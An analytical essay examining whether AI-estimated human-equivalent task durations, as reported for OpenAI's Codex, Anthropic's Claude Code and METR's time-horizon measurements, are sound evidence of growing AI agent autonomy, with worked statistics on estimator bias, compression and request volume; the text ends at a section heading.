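# AI-Estimated Human Task Durations as Evidence of Growing Agent Autonomy

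## What human-equivalent task time measures, and what autonomy means

An AI agent is an AI system with tools that let it act on a user's behalf, such as by running code, editing files, calling other software or sending messages. People give agents jobs that range from a one-line correction to a whole application, and these jobs have no obvious common unit of size. Many developers and researchers measure them by human time. The human-equivalent duration of a task is the time a competent person would need to do it without AI. A task that would take that person eight hours is an "eight-hour task" even if an agent finishes it in one hour.

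For tasks drawn from real use, an AI model usually estimates how long a person would take from the request, the transcript or the finished work, without anyone timing a person. OpenAI did this for Codex, its agent for coding and office work. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) reports that the share of sampled individual users who made at least one request estimated at eight or more human hours rose from 2.1% in December 2025 to 25.6% in May 2026. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* (2026) presents the trend under the heading "Agents work longer hours on harder tasks", though a footnote describes the thresholds as directional rather than exact.

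Autonomy is distinct from human-equivalent task time. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study by Claude's developer, Anthropic, uses the word informally for how far an agent operates without human direction and oversight. It treats autonomy as a feature of a deployment, shaped by the model, the user's habits and the product's design. This definition leaves out the quality of the work, so an agent that ran unattended all night and produced unusable work would count as highly autonomous. For questions about delegation or labor, a more useful definition is how much work an agent completes to an acceptable standard without human correction or steering.

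### From longer tasks to more autonomy

The inference at issue is that agents have become more autonomous, since people now give them tasks with longer estimated durations than before. It may well be right about the direction of the change, but it depends on five premises, each of which could be false even if the others are true.

The model's estimates have to track real human time. A task estimated at eight hours should take a person roughly that long, or at least longer than a task estimated at two.

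Their bias also has to stay constant. An estimator that doubles every duration doesn't change the growth rate, but one that doubles durations in January and triples them in June shows 50% growth even if the true durations stay the same. This estimator drift could happen because a company switches to a new model, or perhaps because users learn to describe the same job at greater length.

The summary statistic also has to reflect the tasks, not the volume of use. Suppose one request in a hundred is long, and this never changes. A user who sends 10 requests a month has about a 10% chance of sending at least one long one, and a user who sends 50 has about a 40% chance. If users go from 10 requests a month to 50, the share with a long request roughly quadruples, even though the mix of requests stays the same.

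For task durations to be evidence of autonomy, the agent also has to complete the tasks. A request records only what somebody wanted. People may ask for a whole application because the agent can build one, or because asking takes very little effort.

The final and least obvious premise is that human time has to track whatever makes work hard to do unsupervised. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a reference page from METR, a research organization that tests AI agents, points out that a thousand one-hour math problems are a one-hour task done a thousand times. Anyone could split them up. Forty human hours might be a correct estimate for making the same small edit in a thousand files, but it would be almost no evidence of autonomy. METR researcher David Rein gave an older example in the AXRP podcast interview *David Rein on METR Time Horizons*. Around 1940, multiplying ten-digit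 numbers was slow and expensive work for people, and machines soon made it trivial.

Rein still defends human time as a measure. Models solve olympiad problems that very few people can solve but struggle with ordinary errands, so the expertise a task requires poorly predicts whether an agent will complete it. The time a task takes people who already have the expertise may better reflect the number of actions it needs, and so something like agency, though Rein calls this an open question. In support of using human time, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) found that its logarithm accounted for about 80% of the variation in models' average success across METR's benchmark tasks.

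### Four quantities on one task

A small repair to METR's own codebase helps distinguish four quantities that people often confuse. A plotting step in a data pipeline had crashed with a "no such file or directory" error. Kwa and colleagues recorded how long a maintainer needed to fix it, and gave the same issue to an outside contractor and to three AI models from 2024.

The maintainer fixed the issue in 5 minutes and the contractor in 81, and both fixes could be merged without changes. The human-equivalent duration is therefore 5 or 81 minutes, depending on the human. Agent run time is how long the AI works, which we can suppose was four minutes here. Human supervision time is the time people spend instructing, correcting and checking the AI. METR's maintainers took about 3.5 minutes on average to review one attempt at an issue of this kind, and contractors took about 8. Success is whether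 the result was acceptable. On a scale from 0 (needs a fundamental rewrite) to 1 (merge as is), OpenAI's o1 averaged 0.875 over six attempts and the older GPT-4o averaged 0.35 over five.

If the person has to do the job by hand after a failed attempt, delegation saves time only when the success rate exceeds review time divided by human-equivalent duration. For the maintainer, that threshold is 3.5/5, or 70%, before counting any time spent writing the request. For the contractor, it is 8/81, or about 10%. These thresholds are rough because the averages cover several issues and easier ones took less time to review. Still, the gap is large enough that the same agent doing the same work would greatly help the contractor while barely helping the maintainer.

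Another issue in the set required adding simple comments to ten Python files. Maintainers did it in about five minutes and a contractor took 93 minutes, but no model succeeded in some 30 attempts. Overall, the models' results fit the contractors' times far better than the maintainers', which suggests that human time predicts agent success best when the human is as new to the project as the agent.

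### The four quantities in Claude Code

Anthropic's study, published in February 2026, tracks run time and supervision in Claude Code, its coding agent. It measures run time by turn. A turn begins when Claude starts working and ends when Claude finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user. The median turn lasted around 45 seconds and stayed between 40 and 55 seconds for months. But the 99.9th percentile, the length that only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes in autumn 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026.

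The longest run times then fell back. Anthropic suggests that the user base, which doubled between January and mid-February, had become more varied, and that people had returned from holiday hobby projects to narrower tasks at work. If so, a change in users could also make the longest runs longer. Run time is also ambiguous because a better model may finish the same job sooner and several agents working in parallel shorten the turn, while more ambitious requests lengthen it. The earlier rise was smooth across model releases, whereas improved capability alone should have produced jumps. Anthropic takes this as a sign that users' growing trust and ambition contributed, along with product changes.

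Anthropic's internal figures come closer to measuring autonomy in the useful sense, because they track both supervision and success. Between August and December, human interventions per session among its own staff fell from 5.4 to 3.3 on average, while the success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. Claude itself rated the sessions' difficulty and decided which had succeeded, so the success figure also depends on an AI's judgment. The number of interventions also doesn't measure how much work they took. METR (2026), in a note on the limits of its own measurements, observes that an agent that needs half as many interventions will probably fail in more complex ways, and each intervention may take more work. If the average intervention at Anthropic had grown from 2 minutes to 3.3, staff would have spent as much time intervening per session as before.

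Among users generally, supervision changed with experience. New users let Claude run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, and users with 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted more often, in around 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. On Anthropic's public API, humans had some involvement in 87% of the agent's actions on the simplest tasks and 67% on highly complex ones. This modestly supports the idea that bigger tasks go with more independence, although Anthropic's first explanation is that approving every step becomes impractical when there are many steps. In Claude Code, the agent stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest.

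Anthropic contrasts these turn lengths with a much larger figure from METR, which found that Claude Opus 4.5, a model of the same period, could complete tasks that take a person nearly five hours with a 50% success rate. Anthropic gives two reasons why the figures are not directly comparable. First, METR tests models in an idealized setting, with no human interaction and no real consequences, whereas in practice Claude pauses for feedback and users interrupt it. Second, the five hours measure how difficult the task is for a person, while a turn length measures elapsed time, which also depends on the speed of the model and the user's computer.

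Anthropic nevertheless concludes that people give models less latitude than the models can handle, which it calls a deployment overhang. The overhang may be real, but comparing five hours with 45 minutes is not evidence for it. METR reports that agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete. An agent working at seven times human speed would finish a task that takes a person 4 hours 49 minutes in 41 minutes, so the two figures could describe the same task.

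### Three ways to assign a duration

A human-equivalent duration can be a model estimate, an expert estimate or a timed baseline. To get a model estimate, researchers prompt an AI with the request, the transcript or the finished work, which is practical for very large numbers of tasks. For an expert estimate, a person judges how long the task would take but isn't timed doing it. A timed baseline records how long somebody actually took.

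All three depend on who does the task. Rein notes that timing people picked at random off the street would be useless, since they don't do such tasks in real life. METR hires professionals who have relevant experience but don't know the particular project, and advises readers to think of its two-hour tasks as ones that would take a new hire or a freelancer two hours. A prompt that asks a model about "an experienced worker" doesn't specify whether that worker knows the project, and the repair above shows that the choice of person can change the time by a factor of 16.

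Timing people is also an imperfect way to measure task length. In a statistical analysis, METR estimated that 80% of single timed attempts fall within about a factor of 3 of a task's true length, and 80% of its researchers' estimates within about a factor of 4. METR also counts only successful attempts, which tends to shorten the recorded length of hard tasks because the people who struggled longest drop out.

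### Logarithms, averages and correlations

Task durations range from seconds to days, so researchers compare them by ratio, using a logarithmic scale. On this scale, the step from 2 minutes to 4 minutes is as large as the step from 4 hours to 8 hours, because both are doublings. Likewise, an estimate of half the true duration is as wrong as an estimate of twice the true duration.

The matching average is the geometric mean, which is the nth root of n values multiplied together. Kwa and colleagues timed people on four software tasks at 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes. The ordinary mean of these times is 46 minutes, while the geometric mean is 33 because the longer times raise it less. METR uses the geometric mean to average repeated timings of the same task, so that one very slow person does not dominate the result. Ordinary means would have been about 25% higher.

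To check estimates against timed durations, researchers often report a correlation. A rank correlation compares only the order of the tasks and equals 1 when the two orders agree exactly. A log correlation compares the logarithms and equals 1 when the points fall on a rising straight line, whatever its height or slope. Neither requires the estimates to be right, as two imaginary estimators show:

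| Timed duration | Estimator A | Estimator B |
|---|---|---|
| 10 min | 2.5 min | 20 min |
| 40 min | 10 min | 40 min |
| 160 min | 40 min | 80 min |
| 640 min | 160 min | 160 min |

Both estimators score a perfect 1 on both measures. Estimator A's estimates are a quarter of the actual time for every task. If typical tasks grow from 10 minutes to 640, a 64-fold rise, A's estimates also rise 64-fold. Estimator B's estimates are too long for short tasks and too short for long ones, which is called compression, so they rise only eightfold. An error by a constant factor, like A's, does not affect growth rates, but it does distort any count of tasks above a fixed length. Both estimators put the longest task, which took more than ten hours, at under three hours.

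Errors can also run the other way. The four timed tasks above came from SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems, and annotators had estimated that each of the four would take under 15 minutes. Kwa and colleagues converted that band to 3.9 minutes, but the timed average was 33 minutes. For two tasks in the band from one to four hours, the converted figure was 120 minutes and the timed average was 132. The estimates rank the two groups correctly, but they imply that the longer tasks take 31 times as long as the shorter ones, while the measured ratio is four. This comparison covers only six tasks, and the annotators had in mind an engineer who had spent a few hours getting familiar with the code, which the timed contractors had not.

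The correlation between estimated and true durations also depends on how widely the tasks vary in length. With estimates as noisy as METR's own, the log correlation is near 0.91 if true durations typically differ from their average by a factor of ten, but about 0.55 if they typically differ by a factor of two. A high correlation over tasks from one minute to one week is therefore weak evidence that the estimator can tell a four-hour job from an eight-hour one.

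### Reading a time horizon off a curve

A time horizon combines human duration with success. METR defines it as the task length, in human time, at which an agent's predicted success rate falls to a stated level, usually 50% or 80%. The agent attempts each task several times and every attempt counts as a pass or a fail. METR then fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that here falls from near 100% on short tasks towards zero on long ones:

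p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here p is the chance of success, t is the time the task takes a human, h is the 50% horizon and β is the steepness. The fit uses the h and β that make the observed passes and failures most likely, and gives less weight to tasks with many near-copies in the suite.

If h = 60 minutes and β = 1, the formula gives 80% at t = 15 minutes, 50% at 60 minutes and 20% at 240 minutes, so the 80% horizon is 15 minutes. With a steeper curve, β = 2, the 80% horizon would be 30 minutes. Kwa and colleagues found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, which corresponds to a β between roughly 0.8 and 1.

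The curve has only two parameters, so results at one end affect the fit at the other. METR tried counting every attempt by Claude Opus 4.6 on tasks under 15 minutes as a success, although the model had a few unexpected failures on them. Without those failures, the fitted curve was steeper. The model's 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though its assumed results were better, and its 80% horizon nearly doubled, to over two hours.

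An agent with a 50% horizon of two hours can succeed consistently on some two-hour tasks and fail consistently on others. OpenAI's GPT-5 has a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded on roughly a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. METR explicitly rejects interpreting the horizon as the length of time an agent can work alone. The estimates are also imprecise: for Claude Opus 4.5, the estimate was 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes.

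Unlike a record of what users ask for, a horizon includes success in its definition, but it is specific to the tasks used to measure it. METR found horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for visual computer use than for software work. Kwa and colleagues scored their longer tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness", such as limited resources or an unfamiliar situation, and found that each additional point lowered success by about 8 percentage points among tasks of the same length. Those tasks averaged 3.2 points, while writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15.

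Errors in the human durations also carry over to the horizon, since h is in the same units as t. If every human duration in the suite were halved, the fitted horizon would halve too, even though the agent had passed and failed the same tasks.

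## Codex requests: a small model's estimates of delegated work

OpenAI's evidence that people give Codex longer tasks appears in one short section and an appendix of a paper mostly about adoption. Johnston and colleagues, from OpenAI and three US universities, used the company's own usage records, so every metric comes from OpenAI, as Constantin noted in *OpenAI says 98% of its employees now use Codex agents* (2026).

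### How the model rates a request

The researchers gave Codex conversations to gpt-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, and asked it to estimate how many minutes of active work an experienced human would need to complete the user's request without AI. The estimate excludes waiting time, approvals, software builds and the agent's own run time. A conversation with no substantive request gets zero minutes. An eight-hour estimate therefore represents more than one day at the office for most people.

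It isn't clear how much of each conversation the model read. The paper says the model analyzed the text of users' queries, but the prompt mentions a transcript, and OpenAI says in a footnote to its summary that the model had access to Codex transcripts. A transcript would help, because "fix the failing tests" could mean five minutes of work or two days, depending on the project. But it could also make the estimate depend on how much the agent did. If agents in May read more files and wrote more code in response to the same request than agents in December, gpt-5-mini might have given the request a longer estimate.

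The sample is 0.1% of accounts on personal plans, from Free to Pro, whose owners had allowed OpenAI to train on their data. It excludes business customers and OpenAI's own staff, who rely on Codex much more. Fewer than 1% of individual users active on ChatGPT or Codex over four weeks used Codex.

The share of sampled users who made at least one request rated over an hour rose from 35.4% in December 2025 to 70.2% in May 2026. At the eight-hour threshold, the share rose from 2.1% to 25.6%.

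Johnston and colleagues don't report how many accounts they sampled, but OpenAI's *Introducing the Codex app* allows a rough estimate. According to that post, more than a million developers used Codex in the month before February 2, 2026. A 0.1% sample of a million accounts is 1,000, and the December sample was probably smaller because it excluded organizations and people who had not allowed training. In a sample of 1,000, 2.1% is 21 people, with a 95% interval of about 1.4% to 3.2%. The rise to 25.6% is too large to be sampling noise, but the increase could be anywhere from about 8-fold to 18-fold.

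Using only messages from May 2026, the researchers also found that the first message in a thread was more than twice as likely as the fourth to ask for over an hour of work. They infer that users start with the broadest request and then narrow it down. The result also offers mild reassurance that gpt-5-mini wasn't rating the whole conversation so far, because later messages should then have scored higher.

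### A test on contest puzzles

To check the estimates, Johnston and colleagues ran the same model on 1,000 random problems from Codeforces, a competitive programming website. Its estimates had a correlation of 0.65 with the average time of the five fastest solvers and 0.69 with the website's difficulty scores. The estimates were generally longer than the solvers' times, which the researchers attribute partly to the solvers being unusually fast. They conclude that the model can distinguish simple tasks from complicated ones.

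That conclusion seems fair for contest problems. Even there, a correlation of 0.65 means a straight-line fit explains only about 42% of the variation. Randomly chosen problems also range from warm-up exercises to ones that very few contestants solve, which raises the correlation. Some of the agreement may also come from memory, since Codeforces problems and discussions of them are widely available online and gpt-5-mini may have seen many in training.

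The larger problem is that contest puzzles are a poor substitute for a day of work. Codeforces rounds typically last two or three hours, so the test contains no solve times near eight hours. A puzzle is also complete as written, and most of the time goes into finding the right idea. A day of software or office work takes long because somebody has to read unfamiliar files, make many small changes, check them and settle questions that the request left open. The estimator has to guess at all of this, and its skill at rating puzzles is weak evidence that it guesses well.

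The test also can't show whether an estimate of eight hours is right on average. The estimates were longer than the times of some of the world's fastest competitive programmers, but the prompt specifies an experienced human, who would presumably be much slower. The estimates could be too long, about right or too short for such a person. They could also be compressed on ordinary work, in which case the model would miss some requests that really take eight hours.

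So the Codeforces test supports using gpt-5-mini to put tasks in rough order. OpenAI's headline figure requires the harder task of identifying the few requests above a fixed duration without including many shorter ones.

### Counting users with at least one long request

The published figures count users by their longest request of the month, so they can rise with volume alone, as in the earlier one-in-a-hundred example. If each request has the same independent chance p of a rating over eight hours, and a user sends n requests in a month, the chance of at least one such rating is:

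1 − (1 − p)^n

Suppose each request has a 0.5% chance of being rated over eight hours. If everybody sends 4 requests a month, 2% of users have at least one such request. If everybody sends 58, 25% do. These figures almost exactly match OpenAI's for December and May, though the chance per request hasn't changed. This is only an illustration, because Johnston and colleagues don't report how many requests people sent. Real requests also aren't independent, since some people habitually ask for large projects and others never do.

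The one-hour figures make it possible to test this explanation a little further. Under the same simple model, we can work out how much the number of requests per user would have to grow to produce each rise without any change in the mix of requests:

| Rated length | Users in December 2025 | Users in May 2026 | Growth in requests per user needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over 1 hour | 35.4% | 70.2% | 2.8-fold |
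| Over 8 hours | 2.1% | 25.6% | 14-fold |

If everybody had sent 14 times as many requests, nearly all users would have had one rated over an hour by May, but 30% did not. If everybody had sent 2.8 times as many, the eight-hour share would have reached only about 6%. So if users were all alike, more requests alone could not explain both rises, and the mix would also have had to shift towards very long requests.

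Users differ, however, which weakens this argument. Growth in request volume can fit both figures if it is uneven enough across users. For example, if the December assumptions still held and by May half of users sent 5 requests a month and the other half sent 125, about 71% of users would have at least one request rated over an hour and 26% would have one rated over eight hours, again without any change in the mix of requests.

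In this example, the average user goes from 4 requests a month to 65, a roughly 16-fold rise. Since the number of weekly Codex users also grew more than fivefold in the first five months of 2026, total requests would have to rise roughly 80-fold. The little public evidence on use per person suggests smaller growth. *OpenAI sees Codex users spike to 1.6 million* (Kahn, 2026) reported that between early February and early March, weekly Codex users more than tripled while the number of tokens (pieces of text) processed each week grew fivefold. Tokens per user therefore rose by at most two thirds. Tokens are an imperfect measure of requests, and these figures cover only one month of the five, but they make a 16-fold rise in requests per user look unlikely. This reading would be wrong if a small group of heavy users sent very many short requests, which use few tokens.

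The volume problem also affects the shape of OpenAI's chart, whose data for February and March are partial. If "partial" means that some days are missing, each user had fewer chances to make a long request in those months, so the shares would be too low even if the estimates were perfect.

### Misrated requests and new users

Using each user's longest rating also makes overestimates matter more than underestimates. If gpt-5-mini rates a one-hour job at nine hours, the user is in the eight-hour group for the whole month, but a user whose ten-hour job it rates at six hours may still qualify through another request. With a 0.5% chance of such an overestimate on each request, a person who sends 58 requests and never asks for a full day of work has a 25% chance of being in the group.

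Less extreme errors can matter too. Suppose gpt-5-mini is as noisy as METR's own researchers, within about a factor of 4 of the true length 80% of the time, and is equally likely to miss high or low. Then a two-hour request has a 10% chance of being rated above eight hours, and a user who makes five such requests in a month has a 41% chance of at least one such rating. An increase in two-hour requests could therefore appear in the chart as a large increase in requests over eight hours. People would be delegating more substantial work, but the chart would greatly exaggerate how much.

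The people in the sample changed as well. On February 2, 2026, OpenAI launched a desktop app for running several agents at once. It also opened Codex to Free and Go users for a limited time and doubled the usage limits on its paid plans. OpenAI's *The Next Era of Knowledge Work* (2026) reports that weekly users grew more than sixfold between the app's launch and June. By then, about 20% of users were knowledge workers outside software development, a group growing more than three times as fast as developers.

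This could push the figures either way. Someone who can't program might ask for a whole application in one message, while a developer would ask for it in twenty pieces. That would raise the share of users with a very long request even though the applications are the same size. But many newcomers on free plans probably try Codex a few times with something small, which would lower the share and make the published rise smaller than the rise among established users.

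### Work requested and work delivered

Even perfect estimates would measure only what users asked for, so a request that Codex botched would count the same as one it completed. Axios' *AI agents are here for real this time* reported that 70.2% of users had made a request "estimated to save" more than an hour of human work, but gpt-5-mini estimated how long a person would need to do the work, not how much time Codex saved. Virtualization Review's *Codex Study Points to Work's Agentic AI Future* (2026) was more careful, noting that the paper doesn't directly prove gains in productivity or software quality.

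This gap matters more because long requests come early in a thread. Suppose a user asks for an application that would take a person ten hours, then sends fifteen messages to fix what the agent got wrong. The opening message puts the user in the eight-hour group, and the fifteen corrections don't change the figure, even though they show how little the agent managed alone.

*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) examines what happens after the request, using almost 18,000 coding sessions from open-source developers who had agreed to log them. About 69% of the data comes from Claude Code, but some comes from Codex. An AI judge scored each session for success from 0 to 100, and 87.5% of sessions scored 50 or more. Human annotators gave similar scores to a sample of 100 sessions. Yet users corrected the agent, reported a failure or interrupted it in about half of all turns, and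 only 59% of the agents' code ended up in users' commits.

Agents in these sessions mostly made useful progress, but they needed a lot of steering, so the success rate at the end of a session doesn't measure autonomy. The success scores may also be too high, since the logs can omit sessions that users abandoned. Baumann and colleagues calculate that if 20% more sessions had been abandoned and scored zero, the average score would fall from 73 to 59. The developers they studied are early adopters working in public, so the exact rates may not apply to Codex users in general. Still, I see no reason to expect that requests for a full day of work need less correction than the average coding turn.

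### Reasons to think the tasks did grow

OpenAI's interpretation has considerable support. Johnston and colleagues describe using the same model and prompt for every month, so the rise can't come from switching to a more generous estimator, although the conversations may have changed in ways that affect the model's errors. The share of users also rose at both the one-hour and eight-hour thresholds, with a proportionally larger rise at eight hours. A shift towards longer tasks would naturally produce this pattern, whereas more requests would produce it only if the growth were very large and uneven.

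Agent run time, which is measured rather than estimated, also grew. OpenAI adds up the active time of all a user's turns in a day, excluding gaps of more than 30 minutes. Overlapping turns each count in full, so the total can exceed 24 hours. At the 99th percentile, OpenAI employees recently ran about 71 hours of agent work in an average day, equivalent to about three agents working around the clock. That was up nearly 88% since April 7. The same percentile rose by about 50% among individual users and 25% among organizational users over the period studied.

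These totals show that the heaviest users gave Codex much more to do, but not that single tasks became longer, because starting twice as many turns of the same length also doubles daily run time. The totals cover only the top 1% of users, while the eight-hour figure covers a quarter of users. The median OpenAI employee had Codex running for 2.5 hours on June 11, and the median user outside the company used it only occasionally during the day.

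People also ran more agents side by side, although OpenAI's two accounts of this are hard to reconcile. *The Next Era of Knowledge Work* reports that roughly half of users ran more than one task at once at some point during the day, up from less than a third in mid-April. But Johnston and colleagues found that 63.9% of individual users and 67.4% of organizational users had no overlapping turns during a week in June. More people should have overlapping turns over a week than over a day, so the two must count differently. Johnston and colleagues count only turns in separate threads that overlap for more than 30 seconds. At OpenAI itself, 10.7% of users ran only one agent at a time that week, and nearly 29% ran five or more at once at some point.

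Running agents in parallel is evidence of some independence, since nobody can watch five agents closely. But it also lets a person send more requests, so it supports the volume explanation as much as the claim that tasks grew.

Evidence from other products supports the trend OpenAI reports. In the SWE-chat data, the share of sessions in which the agent wrote virtually all of the committed code rose from under 20% in February to over 50% in recent months. Anthropic's *Economic Research* describes a similar change in Claude Code over seven months. The share of sessions spent debugging fell by nearly half, while people increasingly had the agent deploy and run code, analyze data and write documents. Neither result depends on gpt-5-mini or on counting each user's longest request. I would be surprised if Codex use had not changed in a comparable way, so I think the direction of OpenAI's trend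 is probably right, but I have much less trust in the twelvefold size of the eight-hour increase.

### Figures that would settle the matter

OpenAI could resolve most of the doubt about volume with data it already has. For May 2026, Johnston and colleagues published the share of messages rated above certain lengths, split by position in the thread. The same figures for December would show whether the requests themselves had changed. If the share of first messages rated over eight hours was the same in both months, people were mostly starting more threads. If the requests did change, the simple model in the table implies that a message's chance of an eight-hour rating rose at least fivefold, and up to 14-fold if people sent no more requests than before.

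The number of requests per user each month would also help, preferably with the spread between light and heavy users. Drawing one request at random from each user each month, and reporting how many of those are rated over eight hours, would keep users from having a better chance of being counted just because they send more requests. Following the same accounts from December to May would separate changes in how people use Codex from the effect of new users joining.

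None of this would fix misrated requests. For that, OpenAI would need experienced workers to estimate how long it would take to do a few hundred requests rated over eight hours and some rated between one and eight. Timing people as they do a few dozen of them would be better still, though expensive.

Evidence of autonomy would have to include how many requests rated over eight hours produced work the user kept, how many corrections that took, and how much time the user spent instructing and checking the agent. Anthropic's research on Claude Code sessions partly measures such outcomes, counting a session as a success when there is verifiable evidence such as passing tests or committed work. If the share of eight-hour requests that users accepted with no more than one correction had also risen between December and May, that would be much better evidence of growing autonomy than the number of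 people who made such a request.

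## Claude conversations: estimates checked against tracked software work

OpenAI checked its estimator on contest puzzles. Anthropic had already run a check closer to ordinary work, using the hours that software developers logged on real jobs. The check appears in *Estimating AI productivity gains from Claude conversations* (2025), which studied 100,000 conversations on Anthropic's chat service, Claude.ai, to measure how much time Claude saves people.

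### What Claude estimated

Claude read each transcript and estimated how many hours a competent professional would need to do the work Claude had done. It also estimated how many minutes the user had spent, including time to read, type, think and review. Claude wrote a few sentences of reasoning before each estimate.

Under this prompt, Claude rated what it had done, whereas OpenAI's model rated what the user had requested. An application that Claude barely started should therefore count for less. Poor work still counts in full because the prompt doesn't mention quality.

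Anthropic also told Claude to assume that the professional had "all relevant context and background information". In METR's plotting repair, the maintainer, who had that context, took 5 minutes, while the contractor, who didn't, took 81 minutes. METR times people who are new to a project, so an hour in Anthropic's data may represent considerably more work than an hour in METR's.

Anthropic then matched each conversation to a task in O*NET, a US government database that lists the tasks in each occupation, and took the median estimate for each task. Management tasks averaged about 2 hours, and food preparation tasks, such as pricing a menu, averaged about half an hour. The overall average was 1.4 hours without AI, and Claude's estimates of how long users took with AI implied a time saving of about 80%.

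The average depends heavily on how it is calculated. *The Anthropic Economic Index report* (Appel, Massenkoff and colleagues, 2026) gives an average of 3.1 hours for conversations on the same website, using a nearly identical prompt. Both samples date from autumn 2025, so tasks are unlikely to have doubled in length between them. However, the 3.1 hours is a mean over conversations, while the 1.4 hours is based on medians, which a few very long conversations barely affect. If estimates within an O*NET task typically differ from the median by a factor of 3.5 and follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, their mean is about 2.2 times their median, which would be enough to explain the gap.

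### Agreement between prompts

Anthropic tested how much the prompt's wording affected the estimates by repeating them with several versions of the prompt on 1,800 conversations that users had agreed to share. One version asked about an "employee with appropriate skills" and another about a "human worker" competent in the field. The log correlations between versions were 0.89 to 0.93.

Agreement between the prompt versions shows that the estimates aren't random, but it doesn't show that they are right. If Claude gave longer durations to longer transcripts, the versions would agree closely without measuring human time. The same model reading the same transcript also tends to repeat its mistakes. One wording could even double every estimate and the correlation would still be 0.9.

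Other evidence suggests that small changes of wording have little effect on the estimates. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko (2026) asked two newer models, Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, how long people would need, as part of *AgentTime*, a benchmark of how well agents judge and control their own run time. Changing "a skilled human professional" to "a human expert" moved the estimates by about 3%, and replacing "complete" with "finish" moved them by 7% to 11%. Whether the prompt assumes a worker who already knows the project probably matters more, but Anthropic doesn't report varying that.

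### A thousand software tickets

To check the estimates against real work, Anthropic used tickets from JIRA, a program teams use to describe and track their work. The tickets came from open-source software projects and included the developers' own estimates and the time they logged. Anthropic gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 only the title and description of each of 1,000 tickets. In one variant, the model also received ten other tickets with their actual times.

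| Estimator | Rank correlation with tracked time | Log correlation with tracked time |
|---|---|---|
| Developers | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.44 | 0.46 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 with ten examples | 0.39 | 0.48 |

Anthropic describes Claude's estimates as only slightly worse than the developers' own, which is fair for how well they rank the tickets by duration. The gap is larger on the log correlation, where a straight-line fit explains about 45% of the variation in tracked time using the developers' estimates and about 21% using Claude's. The log correlation gives more weight to tickets far from the average, so the developers were probably much better at recognizing unusually short and long jobs. Any count of tasks above eight hours depends on recognizing the long ones.

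The developers had an advantage over Claude because they knew the code and had seen how long similar tickets took. A title such as "export fails on large files" might describe a one-line fix or a week of redesign, and someone who has worked on the export code would have a good idea which. The developers' estimates may also look more accurate than they were, because a developer who estimated four hours might stop work at around four hours, or record about that much on the time sheet.

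The ten examples slightly improved the log correlation and slightly worsened the ranking. These small changes suggest that Claude lacked information about the individual tickets more than it lacked a sense of scale.

Claude might estimate times more accurately for conversations than it did for tickets, because a transcript contains the finished work as well as a description of the problem. The conversation prompt also called for reasoning, which Appel and colleagues found substantially improved time estimates, while the JIRA prompt called for a number without explanation. But the tickets cover only software. Claude's estimates for legal, management and teaching tasks have no comparable check, and Anthropic lists the lack of real-world validation among the study's limitations.

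### How compression distorts a trend

Claude's estimates varied much less between short and long tickets than the developers' did. Claude overestimated short tickets and underestimated long ones, and its estimates were too long overall. Anthropic concludes that real differences in task length may be larger than it reports.

The usual way to measure compression is to fit a straight line on logarithmic scales:

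log(estimate) = a + b × log(true duration)

If b is 1, estimates grow in proportion to true durations. If b is 0.5, estimates rise half as much as true durations on the log scale, so a tenfold rise in true duration multiplies the estimate by about 3.2 (the square root of 10). The constant a sets the overall level of the estimates.

Anthropic doesn't publish b for the tickets, but the correlation gives an idea of its size. In a fit of this kind, b equals the log correlation multiplied by the spread of the estimates and divided by the spread of the true durations. With a correlation of 0.46, b is at most 0.46 unless Claude's estimates vary more widely than the tracked times, which is unlikely because Anthropic describes the estimates as compressed. One half is therefore a reasonable illustrative value.

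Part of this compression may come from noise in the time logs. A ticket that would take most developers four hours can take ten because somebody got stuck. An estimate of four hours then looks too short, although it is right for a typical developer. If the logs are as noisy as METR's single timings, 80% of which fall within a factor of 3 of the true length, and logged times typically vary by a factor of 4, then a measured b of 0.46 corresponds to about 0.75 against the tickets' true lengths. A tenfold rise would then appear as a five- to sixfold rise.

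Compression reduces the measured growth in average duration, but its effect on the number of tasks counted above a threshold length is harder to predict. Suppose the median task takes one hour, about two thirds of tasks lie within a factor of 4 of that, and every task then doubles in length. The table compares the truth with two hypothetical estimators, both with b = 0.5 and both right on average for a one-hour task. The first has no random error, and the second has enough that its estimates vary as widely as the true durations.

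| | Median before | Median after | Over 8 hours before | Over 8 hours after | Growth in share over 8 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True durations | 1 h | 2 h | 6.7% | 15.9% | 2.4-fold |
| Compressed estimates | 1 h | 1.4 h | 0.1% | 0.6% | 4.6-fold |
| Compressed and noisy estimates | 1 h | 1.4 h | 6.7% | 10.6% | 1.6-fold |

Both estimators show the median and the ordinary mean rising by 41% when each really doubled. The estimator without random error also misses nearly all tasks of eight hours or more, because a task has to take 64 hours before its estimate reaches eight. But it shows their share growing nearly twice as much as it really did, because 64-hour tasks are so rare at first that a general shift toward longer tasks multiplies them faster. With random error added, the share starts at the right level but grows too little.

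OpenAI's figure of a twelvefold rise in users with eight-hour requests could be too low or too high, depending on how much random error accompanies the compression in gpt-5-mini's estimates.

Compression is also expected when an estimator has little information, because the best guess from a vague title is close to the length of a typical ticket. If tasks generally get longer but the length the model assumes is typical stays the same, its estimates will lag behind. Conversely, a better model can give longer estimates even when tasks haven't changed. If a new version raised b from 0.5 to 0.7, its estimate for the same ten-hour task would go from 3.2 hours to 5. This concern has an empirical basis, since Anthropic found that Sonnet 4.5's estimates correlated better with tracked time than those of its predecessor, Sonnet 4.

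### Do models fall back on a typical human duration?

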